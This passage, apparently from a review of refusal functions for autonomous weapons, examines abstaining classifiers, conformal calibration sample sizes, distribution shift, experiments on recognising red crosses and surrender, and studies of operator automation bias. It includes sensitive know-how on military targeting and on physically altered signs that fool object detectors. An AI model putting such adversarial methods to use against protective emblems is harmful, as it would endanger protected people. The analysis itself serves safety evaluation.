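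The same effect appears in ordinary software. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that sort users' requests into categories and act only when a confidence score is high enough. The target was to sort 90 per cent of accepted requests correctly. When requests that fitted none of the categories rose to 30 per cent of the total, the share of accepted requests sorted correctly fell to 75.3 per cent. Adjusting for the new mix raised it to 93.5 per cent, but the program then accepted only 45.5 per cent of requests. This adjustment used the exact proportions of the new mix. One based on estimated proportions accepted more requests and got more of them wrong.

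### Classifiers that may answer "don't know"

Designers can let a classifier abstain rather than categorize every case. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) calls this selective classification and describes it as trading coverage (the share of cases the classifier decides) for accuracy.

Geifman and El-Yaniv turned the idea into a procedure for neural networks. It starts with a finished classifier and a set of labelled images that played no part in its training:

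1. Rank the images by the classifier's highest score, so that the most confident answers come first.
2. Pick a cut-off and count the mistakes among the images above it.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is reasonably compatible with that count.
4. If this rate is below the target, try a looser cut-off. If it is above the target, try a stricter one.

On a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, their network was correct about 93.5 per cent of the time when it had to answer every case. With the procedure, they could guarantee, with 99.9 per cent confidence, an error rate below 1 per cent on the cases it answered, which were about 78 per cent of the total, and a stronger network would answer more.

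This guarantee covers all answered cases together, which is a serious weakness for a weapon. Suppose a classifier answers 10,000 cases, 100 of them protected, and gets every protected case wrong and every other case right. Its error rate is 1 per cent. Rava and Gang point out that a pooled error rate can be small while the error rate for one class is large, if that class contributes few decisions. They therefore set a separate limit for each class and look for the rule that abstains least while meeting both limits. On US reoffending data, with both limits at 25 per cent, an ordinary Neyman–Pearson classifier kept one error rate within its limit, but the other was far above its limit. With abstention allowed, both error rates were typically below the limit.

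When scores overlap, abstention often helps in medicine because a doctor can order another test for an undecided patient. A weapon that cannot contact anyone has to treat "don't know" as a refusal. This is safe for protected people, but every undecided lawful target becomes a false refusal, so abstention does not avoid the false refusals in the earlier table. It helps a weapon only if another step follows, such as a closer pass, a reading from a different sensor or a decision by a person.

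### How a set of protected cases limits the miss rate

All these rules need a threshold, which engineers have to set from a limited number of examples. The obvious method is to score a sample of protected cases and choose the threshold at which the weapon would fail to recognise at most the permitted share of them. Tong and colleagues tried this 1,000 times on simulated data with a limit of 5 per cent. The true error rate exceeded the limit about half the time, because a threshold that just meets the limit on one sample is as likely as not to exceed it on new cases.

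Conformal prediction is a family of methods that correct for this. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that it works with any classifier and makes no assumption about the shape of the data. Its output is a set of categories that are still plausible for a given image, and the weapon would refuse whenever that set includes "protected". In the version that matters here, called class-conditional, engineers calibrate each category separately. For the protected category, they would proceed as follows:

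1. Collect $n$ protected cases that the classifier has never seen, and record the protected score of each.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a limit $\alpha$ on the miss rate, and calculate $\alpha(n+1)$, rounding down to a whole number $k$.
4. Set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, and refuse any target that scores at or above it.

With 199 protected tents and a limit of 5 per cent, $k$ is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score.

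The reason it works is simple. If a new protected case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any position in the ranking of all $n+1$ scores. The chance that it falls below the $k$-th lowest calibration score is therefore at most

$$\frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The same formula gives the number of cases a strict limit requires. The lowest usable score is the first, so $k$ must be at least 1, and $n$ must be at least $1/\alpha - 1$. A limit of 0.1 per cent therefore requires 999 protected cases. With 998, no score is low enough, and only a threshold that refuses everything preserves the guarantee. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) states an equivalent rule: a category with too few examples is included in every set of plausible answers.

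With 999 cases, the threshold is the lowest score, so a single blurred photograph, or a command post mislabelled as a hospital, can set the threshold the weapon applies to every target. In the dusk-tent example, two protected tents in 100 scored below 0.1, and a threshold of 0.1 meant refusing 71 per cent of command posts. A threshold below the lowest score would mean refusing even more of them. The guarantee also holds for a bad classifier. One that scored at random would meet the 0.1 per cent limit by refusing about 99.9 per cent of lawful targets along with the protected ones.

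The promise is also an average over all the sets of calibration cases that engineers might have collected. They collect only one. Angelopoulos and Bates give the formula for how much the true miss rate varies from one set to another. With 999 cases and a 0.1 per cent limit, there is a 37 per cent chance that the weapon's true miss rate is above the limit. Tong and colleagues offer a stronger promise, that the rate is below the limit with a chosen level of confidence. If $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of being wrong, the minimum number of cases is

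$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Setting the threshold requires 59 cases for a limit of 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1 per cent at the same confidence. Engineers need other cases to test the finished weapon.

Such numbers are hard to reach when the events are rare. Tong and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where missing a real one is worse than raising a false alarm. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations in the data preceded a mass killing. With so few, they suggested that if analysts wanted to raise false alarms in no more than 40 per cent of the other cases, a realistic limit on missed killings might be 20 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence. Images of field hospitals are easier to collect than examples of mass killings, since an army can put up tents and photograph them. Images of people surrendering or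 lying wounded in real combat are much scarcer, and actors may not move the way those people do.

### An average can hide those whom the weapon always misses

A limit on the miss rate for the whole protected category has the same weakness as a pooled error rate, because all the errors can fall on one part of the category. If one protected object in 1,000 is an inflatable clinic, a weapon could attack every inflatable clinic it meets and still have a miss rate of 0.1 per cent. A stricter limit shrinks the group that can be missed entirely but does not remove the problem. The people most at risk are those with unusual equipment, often in the poorest hospitals and the newest improvised ones.

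Ideally, the guarantee would hold for every individual image, so that no hospital was at greater risk because of its appearance. Angelopoulos and Bates report that this is impossible in general, because no finite set of examples contains enough cases exactly like the new one. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) examines a guarantee for every subgroup above a minimum size, which can be useful only if engineers restrict which subgroups count. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) instead controls how unevenly errors fall across cases, which is achievable but does not provide a guarantee for each case.

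Engineers can set a separate guarantee for each group they name in advance, such as marked hospitals, ambulances, shelters and people with raised hands, but each group needs its own calibration cases. Twenty groups at a 0.1 per cent limit would need at least 19,980 cases in total, even with the weaker guarantee that holds only on average.

Priye and colleagues required a program to be right about at least 90 per cent of the cases it accepted in every group, and calculated how many accepted examples would give an 80 per cent chance of proving it. For a program whose true error rate was 5 per cent, one group needed 179 examples, and fifty groups needed 450 each. If the true error rate was 9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent limit, fifty groups needed 13,407 each. Adding groups increased the number of examples needed per group much less than having a classifier that only just met the standard.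 A weapon's designers would therefore gain more from bringing the classifier's error rate well below the limit than from collecting more test images for one that barely meets it.

Merging groups reduces the number of cases required. In one experiment by Priye and colleagues, forbidding mergers between different kinds of request reduced the share of traffic the program could serve with a guarantee by 17 to 25 percentage points. They still recommend keeping legally defined groups separate. An army that merged ambulances with hospitals could satisfy the limit for "medical" while attacking far too many ambulances.

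Naming groups also has the same gap as a blocklist, since nobody can list every makeshift clinic in advance.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The proofs all require new protected cases to resemble the calibration cases, as if they all came from the same pool. Distribution shift can break this assumption before the weapon arrives. The calibration images may also be less varied than their number suggests. For example, 999 photographs of one hospital from a single drone flight are closer to one case than to 999.

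Rava and Gang show that the limits on both error rates, including the miss rate, still hold when the base rate changes, as long as the images within each class look as they did before.

A change within the protected class is much more harmful. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) comes from a different field but proves a bound that applies easily here. If the new cases differ from the old ones by $\rho$, the chance of error can rise by up to $\rho$. This difference is measured by total variation, the largest change in the probability of any kind of case. Suppose that 1 per cent of protected sites are now of a type missing from the calibration images. A promised miss rate of 0.1 per cent could then become 1.1 per cent, eleven times as high. The strictest guarantees are therefore the easiest to break, because a change too small to notice can be many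 times larger than the promised miss rate.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that the weapon cannot, in general, adapt by studying unlabelled footage of the new area. Imagine two wars that produce exactly the same drone footage, including many tents of a new pattern. In one war, all the new tents are command posts, while in the other some of them are hospitals. The two wars need different thresholds, so no method that uses only the footage can choose correctly in both, however much of it there is. In one of their experiments, classifiers were moved to data from another sensor. Sets meant to contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time then contained it about half the time, and almost never for the worst category.

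*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves that, without labelled cases from the new conditions, any method whose guarantee holds in every possible situation must sometimes be nearly useless. In the worst case with two categories and a 0.1 per cent error limit, the method would almost always answer "it could be either", so a weapon that refused whenever "protected" was possible would hardly ever attack.

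There are three ways to recover a useful guarantee, and each has a price.

Engineers can assume that the change is limited. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, obtain guarantees without new labels when the images within each category differ from the old ones by only a bounded amount. Their method returns longer lists of plausible categories, which for a weapon would mean more refusals. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested several such methods on deliberately damaged photographs and found that the most robust one kept its guarantee only at the two mildest of five levels of damage. Somebody still has to decide how large a change to allow for, and an enemy who changes tactics has no reason to stay within that limit.

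They can also collect labelled cases from the new area. Han and colleagues give a procedure for such an audit, which sets a new threshold for each category but sets none where there are too few cases. For ten types of protected object, a 0.1 per cent limit and 95 per cent confidence, their formula requires about 6,000 labelled cases of each type. Labelling these cases would be harder in a war than in a hospital study, where a biopsy can establish the right label. Someone would have to find out what was in thousands of tents behind enemy lines before the enemy changed its equipment again.

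The remaining option is to refuse more. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee against arbitrary change must either rest on assumptions about the change or allow the system not to act in some cases. In PQ learning, a framework from 2020, a classifier abstains on inputs that it cannot reliably label. A later variant lets the system reject a whole new environment instead of judging case by case, which for a weapon would mean staying on the ground. This fits a refusal requirement very well, but PQ learning assumes that the right label for any given image stays the same. That assumption fails if an army moves its headquarters into tents like those of a hospital, because an image that once showed a hospital can now show a headquarters.

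Monitoring the weapon in use is a sensible addition, but it can be slow to detect problems. Priye and colleagues simulated a change in which the inputs looked the same but the right answers had shifted by 2.5 per cent. Their monitor detected the change within 2,000 checks only 11.3 per cent of the time. Each check also requires someone to find out what the right answer was, and if the weapon has already fired, that comes too late to protect the people at the target.

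Confidence scores are an unreliable warning in these conditions. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that classifiers became confidently wrong as conditions diverged from those in training, so abstention no longer picked out the hard cases. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a model's confidence fell only modestly when the experimenters removed two thirds of a video's frames. Because confidence may stay high even when evidence is missing, condition $V$ in the refusal rule, the separate check on what the sensor could have seen, becomes more important.

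### Inputs unlike anything in training

To answer "none of these", a classifier has to detect that an input is unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution". Engineers would like a detector that learns to recognise such inputs, but this is difficult because the training images contain only familiar things and an unfamiliar object could be anything.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024), the journal version of 2022 work, proves that in some settings no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, however many training images it has. The clearest case is when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. If an unfamiliar clinic can produce the same image as a familiar command post, a detector that accepts the command post also accepts the clinic. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) adds that detection is not always learnable even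 without overlap, because the training images do not show where familiar inputs end and unfamiliar ones begin.

These results do not rule out detectors that work well on particular kinds of object. Fang stresses that some conditions of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and gives other conditions under which learning is possible. *A Closer Look* finds that several of the negative results become positive under a less demanding definition of learning. A detector whose only permitted target is a large military radar might reliably reject haystacks, buses and market stalls, since few things resemble such a radar. The task would be much harder if the permitted target were a tent.

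A specification can require a tested detection rate on a stated list of unfamiliar objects, but it cannot guarantee that the weapon will detect every unfamiliar object. Limiting the weapon to a narrow set of permitted targets protects objects outside the list better than a detector does.

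## Experiments on recognising protected people and objects

An army can enforce a limit on how often a classifier overlooks a red cross, a white flag or a wounded soldier only if someone measures that rate. The trials that came closest to doing so, in Australia, produced example images but no error rates. The other evidence comes from related problems, such as recognising gestures from a drone or answering questions about photographs.

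### Red crosses, white flags and raised hands

Devitt and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, on video of a mobile military hospital. A detector finds the objects in a picture, draws a box around each one, and then classifies it by labelling the box. In the hospital video, Faster R-CNN drew boxes around the tents and lorries, and smaller boxes around the red crosses on them. A simple rule can then infer that a cross inside a tent's box is on the tent.

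Two Australian companies, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies, ran the trials on surrender. The program labelled a person holding a white flag and wearing no uniform, another with hands behind the head, and two people with raised hands standing apart from a rifle.

The paper presents both sets of results as example images. It doesn't report the number of test scenes or the rate of either error, so readers cannot tell how often the software succeeds. The images do show that off-the-shelf software can find an emblem or a posture that is clearly visible to the camera. Devitt and colleagues also suggest that emblem recognition could have saved lives in the attacks on hospitals in Yemen, but that would require a sensor that can detect the cross. Settling the question would mean filming the same marked tents with the sensors that weapons carry, from the distances at which those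 weapons attack.

Devitt and colleagues also propose looking for a sequence in which a person holds a gun, discards it and then raises both hands. This would be better evidence of surrender than a single frame, but a drone that arrives after the gun is on the ground would record only the end of the sequence.

Cyborg Dynamics also makes Athena AI, a decision-support tool. Bradley (2021), in *Athena AI helps soldiers on the battlefield identify protected targets*, describes it as a way to warn soldiers against targeting hospitals, civilians and enemy troops who have surrendered. The company checks the output of one network against a second. *Teal 2 Drone Now with AI Computer Vision Capabilities* (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2023) reports that Athena processed thermal video from a night flight in 2023. Both articles rely on the companies' own descriptions and give no error rates. The night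 flight tested target recognition, which is a different task from detecting a red cross at night.

The handful of successes in the Australian images cannot establish how reliably a program recognises surrender. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a program misses fewer than one surrender in 1,000, testers would need to try it on about 3,000 varied surrenders without a miss.

Such footage is hard to find. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, suggest training a classifier on drone videos from the internet, split equally between day and night scenes. They don't train one, but they show eight frames from YouTube, five of them with wounded or dead people or a stretcher party and three with soldiers hiding. Whoever labels clips like these has to judge whether a motionless soldier is wounded, dead or waiting in ambush. That judgement may be wrong,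 and a classifier tested on the clips is scored on whether it agrees with it.

### Gestures and injuries seen from a drone

Experiments on controlling drones by gesture do report error rates. In *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026), a person indoors signalled to a hovering drone. The software found the hand in more than 98 per cent of frames, but a learned classifier read the gesture correctly in only 85 per cent, and a simpler hand-written rule in 65 per cent. Most of the gap between the classifier and the rule came from the signals for "forward" and "back".

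The sample was also smaller than the number of frames suggests, because the person held a gesture only 42 times for each method. The learned classifier got 38 right, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 96 per cent. *UAV (Unmanned Aerial Vehicles)* (2024) describes an older outdoor collection of 119 clips of signals for directing a drone, and a baseline program classified 91.9 per cent correctly. In both cases the people wanted the drone to understand them and used signals from a fixed list.

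People who surrender have no such list, and their gestures can also mean other things. In *FR-GESTURE* (2026), a set of signals for firefighters and other rescuers working with robots, raised hands mean "I need help", and raised hands with the palms crossed mean the operation is finished. A weapon that only has to hold fire can safely confuse surrender with a call for help, but not with a soldier directing other troops, so a test needs to count the second error separately.

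Marcu, Costea and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time body pose non-verbal communication with a consistency-based reliability measure*, compared twelve models on recognising ten body-language messages, such as "come to me" and "go away", using only the positions of 17 points on the body. The messages did not include surrender, and their own recordings, about 157,000 frames, came from three people filmed indoors.

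They also tested a way for a model to notice that it might be wrong. The model predicts how a movement will continue, classifies its own prediction, and repeats this ten times. If the label keeps changing, the system should defer. Marcu and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that however long the label stays the same, the probability that it is right cannot exceed

$$\frac{f_r f_g}{1 + f_r f_g}$$

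Here $f_r$ measures how strongly the classifier favours the right label over its closest rival, and $f_g$ measures how strongly the predicted movements favour it. If both are 10, the limit is 99 per cent. If both are only 1.1 because the two movements look nearly alike, the limit is 55 per cent, little better than a coin toss. On recordings of ordinary conversation, where the models recognised the categories barely better than chance, consistency did not indicate accuracy. A model that repeatedly labels a motionless soldier "in ambush" may therefore be no more reliable than one that does so once.

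The closest experiment on recognising wounded people comes from a project to help medics. In *ATRACT*, Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) used a drone to film healthy cadets acting out an arm injury, a head injury, a limp and a collapse. The cadets also crawled and ran, which the team classed as uninjured actions. Chest sensors recorded heart and breathing rates, and the team used records from intensive-care patients to make some of these readings resemble those of injured people. Using both video and sensor data, the system identified the correct action 85.7 per cent of the time.

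That figure does not measure how often the system failed to recognise an injured person. Suppose the test had 100 clips of each action, so that about 86 of the 600 answers were wrong. The system could have mislabelled injured cadets as uninjured in anywhere from none of their clips, if every error confused one injury with another, to more than one in five, if every error was of this kind. Enemy soldiers would also not be wearing the attacker's chest sensors, and Ahmad and colleagues call video from above brittle evidence on its own. The category "crawling" is another problem, because a soldier too badly hurt to stand may crawl.

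### Distance, new places and unfamiliar objects

Distance limits what any program can recognise. If a camera's image is 3,840 pixels wide and its view is 1.4 times as wide as its distance from the scene, it records about 55 pixels per metre at 50 metres, so a forearm ten centimetres wide covers five or six pixels. At 500 metres the forearm covers half a pixel, and a red cross one metre wide covers about five. A thermal camera 640 pixels wide with the same field of view would record about nine pixels per metre at 50 metres. A zoom lens restores the detail but shows a smaller area, which may leave out the stretcher or the discarded rifle beside a person. Smoke and debris also make recognition harder, and *DisasterVLG* (2026) names both as reasons why general-purpose models struggle with images of disasters.

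A classifier can also become less accurate on clear images when they come from a new place or time. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) measured this on satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use, including hospitals, places of worship and military facilities. The classifier was right about 60 per cent of the time on images from the years it had trained on, and 53 per cent on later ones. That average does not show how much worse it did in Africa, where it was right on only 32 per cent of the later images.

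Detectors for unfamiliar objects have a similar weakness. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared many of them on a large collection of photographs. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, the better methods picked out the unfamiliar one more than nine times in ten if it was very different from the training images, but fewer than eight times in ten if it was similar. An inflatable clinic would be one of the harder cases if the training images included army tents that looked much like it.

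A shortage of training images can also lead classifiers to miss objects more often than they raise false alarms. *Flexible image analysis for law enforcement agencies with deep neural networks* (2024) describes more than 600 small classifiers, each trained to recognise one type of firearm or armoured vehicle, often from few examples. They seldom raised a false alarm but often missed the correct object, because many types looked alike. In a blocklist of protected objects, the same pattern would leave many of those objects unprotected, and users would notice little wrong because the weapon would rarely refuse a lawful target.

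### What general-purpose models see

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language, could serve as a second check on a specialised classifier. In early 2025, the best three models in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) were right about 55 to 65 per cent of the time on one set of images. Such models have improved quickly, and newer ones have since replaced all three.

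*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of a group's four variants four times. For the same five models, this averaged 85.8 per cent.

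Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Partly hidden objects also caused repeated errors. A refusal function has to make the same kinds of judgement to determine whether a cross is on a tent or on the lorry in front of it, or whether a soldier's hands are empty.

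More computing time helped little on visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues cut one model's reasoning from high to low, its consistency score fell by only 3 percentage points on visual questions, compared with 42 on mathematical and algorithmic ones. The models also rarely abstained when they should have, declining to commit to an answer in only 4 per cent of the cases they got wrong. Some models hedged more often, but Kelly and colleagues did not check how often they hedged when they were right, so it is unclear whether hedging is a useful warning of error.

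These percentages do not predict how often the models would misclassify a hospital. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly during development, which makes the exam harder than a random sample of easy questions. None of the questions concerned weapons. The gap between one correct answer and 16 is more relevant, because a drone classifies many frames as it approaches, and one misclassified frame may be enough to release the weapon.

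A different view may help more than another attempt with the same image. When one of the twelve best models failed in a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. The variants were separate questions rather than photographs of one scene from different angles, so they are only loosely comparable to the views from a circling drone. If the comparison holds, the weapon should refuse when any view suggests protection, because a majority vote would discard the one view in which the red cross was visible.

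A second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and the evidence on how often models do this is mixed. In one group of spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Failures were more scattered in *HumanVQA* (2026). Of the 518 questions that at least 85 per cent of people answered correctly, only two were answered wrongly by nine or more of the eleven strong models. The way Kelly and colleagues chose questions for *Humanity's First Exam* probably favoured weaknesses that models share. *HumanVQA* may therefore be the better guide to ordinary images, and *Humanity's First Exam* to difficult ones, for which a second check matters most.

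*HumanVQA* also offers some support for using machines to catch people's mistakes. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that people got wrong. Many of these questions came from a collection that tests whether a viewer can find small details in large images. Finding an emblem in the corner of a wide aerial photograph is a similar task.

Recognising what something is for remains hard. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, models misidentified "an object, person, or role" 181 times, and still did so 147 times when they worked as agents, taking many steps on the same tasks. Such errors matter because a person's role often determines whether an attack is lawful.

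### Who benefits when a classifier abstains

Letting a classifier abstain can raise its average accuracy while barely improving, or even lowering, its accuracy for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect on five image and text datasets. In the chest X-ray dataset, a medical device was usually visible when the patient had the disease, so a classifier could learn to look for the device. It was then likely to miss the disease in patients without a device.

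Suppose a classifier that has learned to recognise field hospitals mainly by their red crosses is shown 100 unmarked clinics. It labels 60 of them "command post" with high confidence and recognises the other 40 with low confidence. If it abstains on the 50 least certain cases, it drops all 40 correct answers and only 10 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls from 40 per cent on all 100 cases to zero on the 50 it still decides.

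The outcome is less perverse for a weapon that treats abstention as refusal. Abstaining reduces the number of clinics attacked from 60 to 50, because the 40 clinics it had recognised were already safe. If the weapon had also misread ten marked hospitals, all with low confidence, abstention would save all ten, and the total number of hospitals and clinics attacked would fall from 70 to 50. Half of that improvement would come from the marked hospitals, and the weapon would still attack half of the unmarked clinics. A commander who saw only the overall figure might send the weapon to places where most clinics are unmarked.

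Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy in training classifiers to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved the results for all groups. *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (2021) then introduced a training method meant to make abstention help each group. Both approaches need training data labelled by group. This limits their military use, because an army can record whether a hospital is marked but cannot balance its training data for a type of clinic it has never thought of.

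### Altered objects and the stop-sign dispute

Deliberate changes to an object can mislead a classifier even when people hardly notice them. Galliott and Scholz recount a dispute about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Eykholt and colleagues altered stop signs so that the changes looked like ordinary wear, and a classifier identified every one as a speed-limit sign. Lu and colleagues then showed signs of this kind to standard detectors, which recognised them as stop signs every time. They argued that the first experiment had made deception too easy because the classifier received neatly cropped pictures, whereas a real system has to find the sign first.

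Galliott and Scholz agree with Lu and colleagues, doubting that any alteration could defeat a detector at every angle, distance and light level, though they call for more research. The question matters to their proposal for a short list of prohibitions because a red cross is a simple painted sign, much like a stop sign.

Later experiments weakened their case. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), by members of the first team, reported altered signs that deceived detectors too. Faster R-CNN, the program in the Australian hospital demonstration, missed one such sign in about 86 per cent of video frames indoors, but only 40 per cent outdoors.

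*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) reports tests on commercial cars in which altered signs defeated some functions every time but succeeded much less often overall than academic tests had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign in memory once they have recognised it. A refusal function could likewise keep refusing after a single clear view of an emblem, although this would cause more false refusals when the emblem was misidentified. None of these experiments used protective emblems seen from the air, so they show that a weakness exists but not how large it would be in a weapon.

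### When status depends on conduct

A program that misreads a cooperative person in a well-lit room is unlikely to do better with a frightened person seen through smoke, so low accuracy in a laboratory test is a good reason to reject it. High accuracy is weaker evidence, because actors, clear weather and a balanced set of images can all make the task easier than it would be in war. Laboratory tests can also show which of two sensors or classifiers is better at finding red crosses, provided the two are compared fairly on the same images.

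More images and better cameras would reduce these problems, but they would not help where the label describes appearance instead of legal status. *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) describes a crude example, in which a classifier learned to recognise hand-held weapons and the display put a red box around anyone it linked with one, as a "probable terrorist". It would mark a hospital guard with a rifle the same way, regardless of the guard's legal status.

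A standard accuracy test would not reveal this mistake. Suppose a test includes 1,000 images of people labelled "fighter" because they are armed, but 100 of them are hospital guards. A classifier that agrees with every label scores 100 per cent and exposes all 100 guards to attack. To discover the error, the testers would have to find out who each person was and what they were doing, then relabel the images.

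Even correct labels would not help a classifier identify a tent that looks the same from outside whether it holds a clinic or a command post. A longer video can show a soldier dropping a rifle or stretchers going into a tent, but not what happened before filming began or what is happening inside the tent. In these cases, however accurate the classifier is in the laboratory, its only safe output is a refusal unless someone who knows the missing facts reports them.

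## Experiments on people who supervise or override a refusal

A person watching a weapon's video may know something the image doesn't show, such as a radio report that a tent has become a clinic, or may notice a red cross that the classifier missed. The protection this adds depends on how often the person and the classifier misjudge the same target, and on whose decision stands when they disagree.

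### Two chances to stop an attack

Devitt and colleagues list the possible outcomes for a weapon with MinAI, the short list of built-in prohibitions. The operator and the machine each judge whether the target is protected, and either can stop the attack. The last column below adds the outcomes under a different rule, where the operator can override the machine's refusal and does so whenever the two disagree.

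| The target is | Operator's judgement | Machine's judgement | Result if either can stop the attack | Result if the operator overrides refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | protected | protected | spared | spared |
| Protected | protected | not protected | spared | spared |
| Protected | not protected | protected | spared | attacked |
| Protected | not protected | not protected | attacked | attacked |
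| Lawful | protected | protected | false refusal | false refusal |
| Lawful | protected | not protected | false refusal | false refusal |
| Lawful | not protected | protected | false refusal | attacked |
| Lawful | not protected | not protected | attacked | attacked |

If either the operator or the machine can stop an attack, protection fails only when both miss a protected target. Suppose the operator misses 5 per cent of protected targets and the machine misses 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, both miss $0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.5$ per cent, a tenth of the operator's own rate. False refusals also become more common. If the operator wrongly spares 5 per cent of lawful targets and the machine 10 per cent, together they wrongly spare $1 - 0.95 \times 0.90 = 14.5$ per cent.

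The operator's and the machine's misses are unlikely to be independent when both look at the same picture. For example, neither can see a coloured cross that does not show up in an infrared image. The joint miss rate is the operator's 5 per cent miss rate multiplied by the share of the operator's missed targets that the machine also misses. If that share is 60 per cent, the joint rate is 3 per cent. If it is 100 per cent, the joint rate is 5 per cent and the machine catches none of the operator's misses. Testers therefore need to know how the machine performs on the targets that people miss, which cannot be worked out from its overall miss rate.

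Separate sources can also share an error. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, and two Rangers were wounded.

Operators who overlook the errors they share with the machine will be overconfident when it agrees with them. Suppose half of all candidates are protected and the error rates are as above. If the errors are independent, a target that both judge lawful has about a 1 in 170 chance of being protected. If the machine misses everything the operator misses, the chance is about 1 in 18. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists make this mistake, treating their own information and an AI's prediction as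 statistically independent. They also gave the AI too little weight. Showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance, but giving them background information that the AI lacked did. For a weapon, this favours giving the operator a report from the ground over a second opinion on the same image.

### How far people give way to a machine

People change their minds when a machine's output contradicts their judgement, but the operator's judgement is fixed in the table. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against better evidence.

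Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how advice affects people's identification of aircraft, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and the person could change their answer.

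People switched 23 per cent of their answers. Random advice agrees with a two-way choice about half the time, so if nobody switched after agreement, people switched in about 46 per cent of disagreements. The predicted chance of switching on an AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25 per cent for people with more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the chance of switching by only 1.7 percentage points. These figures count switches to right and wrong answers alike, so they measure how easily advice changes people's answers.

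In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials analysed, including those with correct advice, against 9.0 per cent for the others. For trials with wrong advice only, a model that adjusts for other differences predicts rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Military training may explain the gap, but the study cannot prove it, and the two groups took the test three years apart.

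The same study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That rate would be alarming for a refusal function, but it probably overstates the problem. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the study counted every easy round with AI advice, so many of the "rejections" seem to come from people who were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

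People deferred much more in an experiment that looked more like a strike. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight aerial images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol, for about two thirds of a second each. They then showed one of the images again without its symbol. Participants said whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

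When the robot disagreed, people reversed their judgement 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67 per cent in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy in those cases fell from an initial 72 per cent to 54 per cent in the first experiment, and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. Making the robot lifelike made little difference, since people still reversed their judgement 65 per cent of the time when a plain machine answered in a text box.

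Some of this deference was reasonable given what participants believed. They were unsure what they had seen, could not check it, and in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The participants were students and members of the public, and the task tested memory more than recognition. People who first answered "civilian" were less likely to reverse their answer than people who first answered "enemy", which is mildly encouraging for protection.

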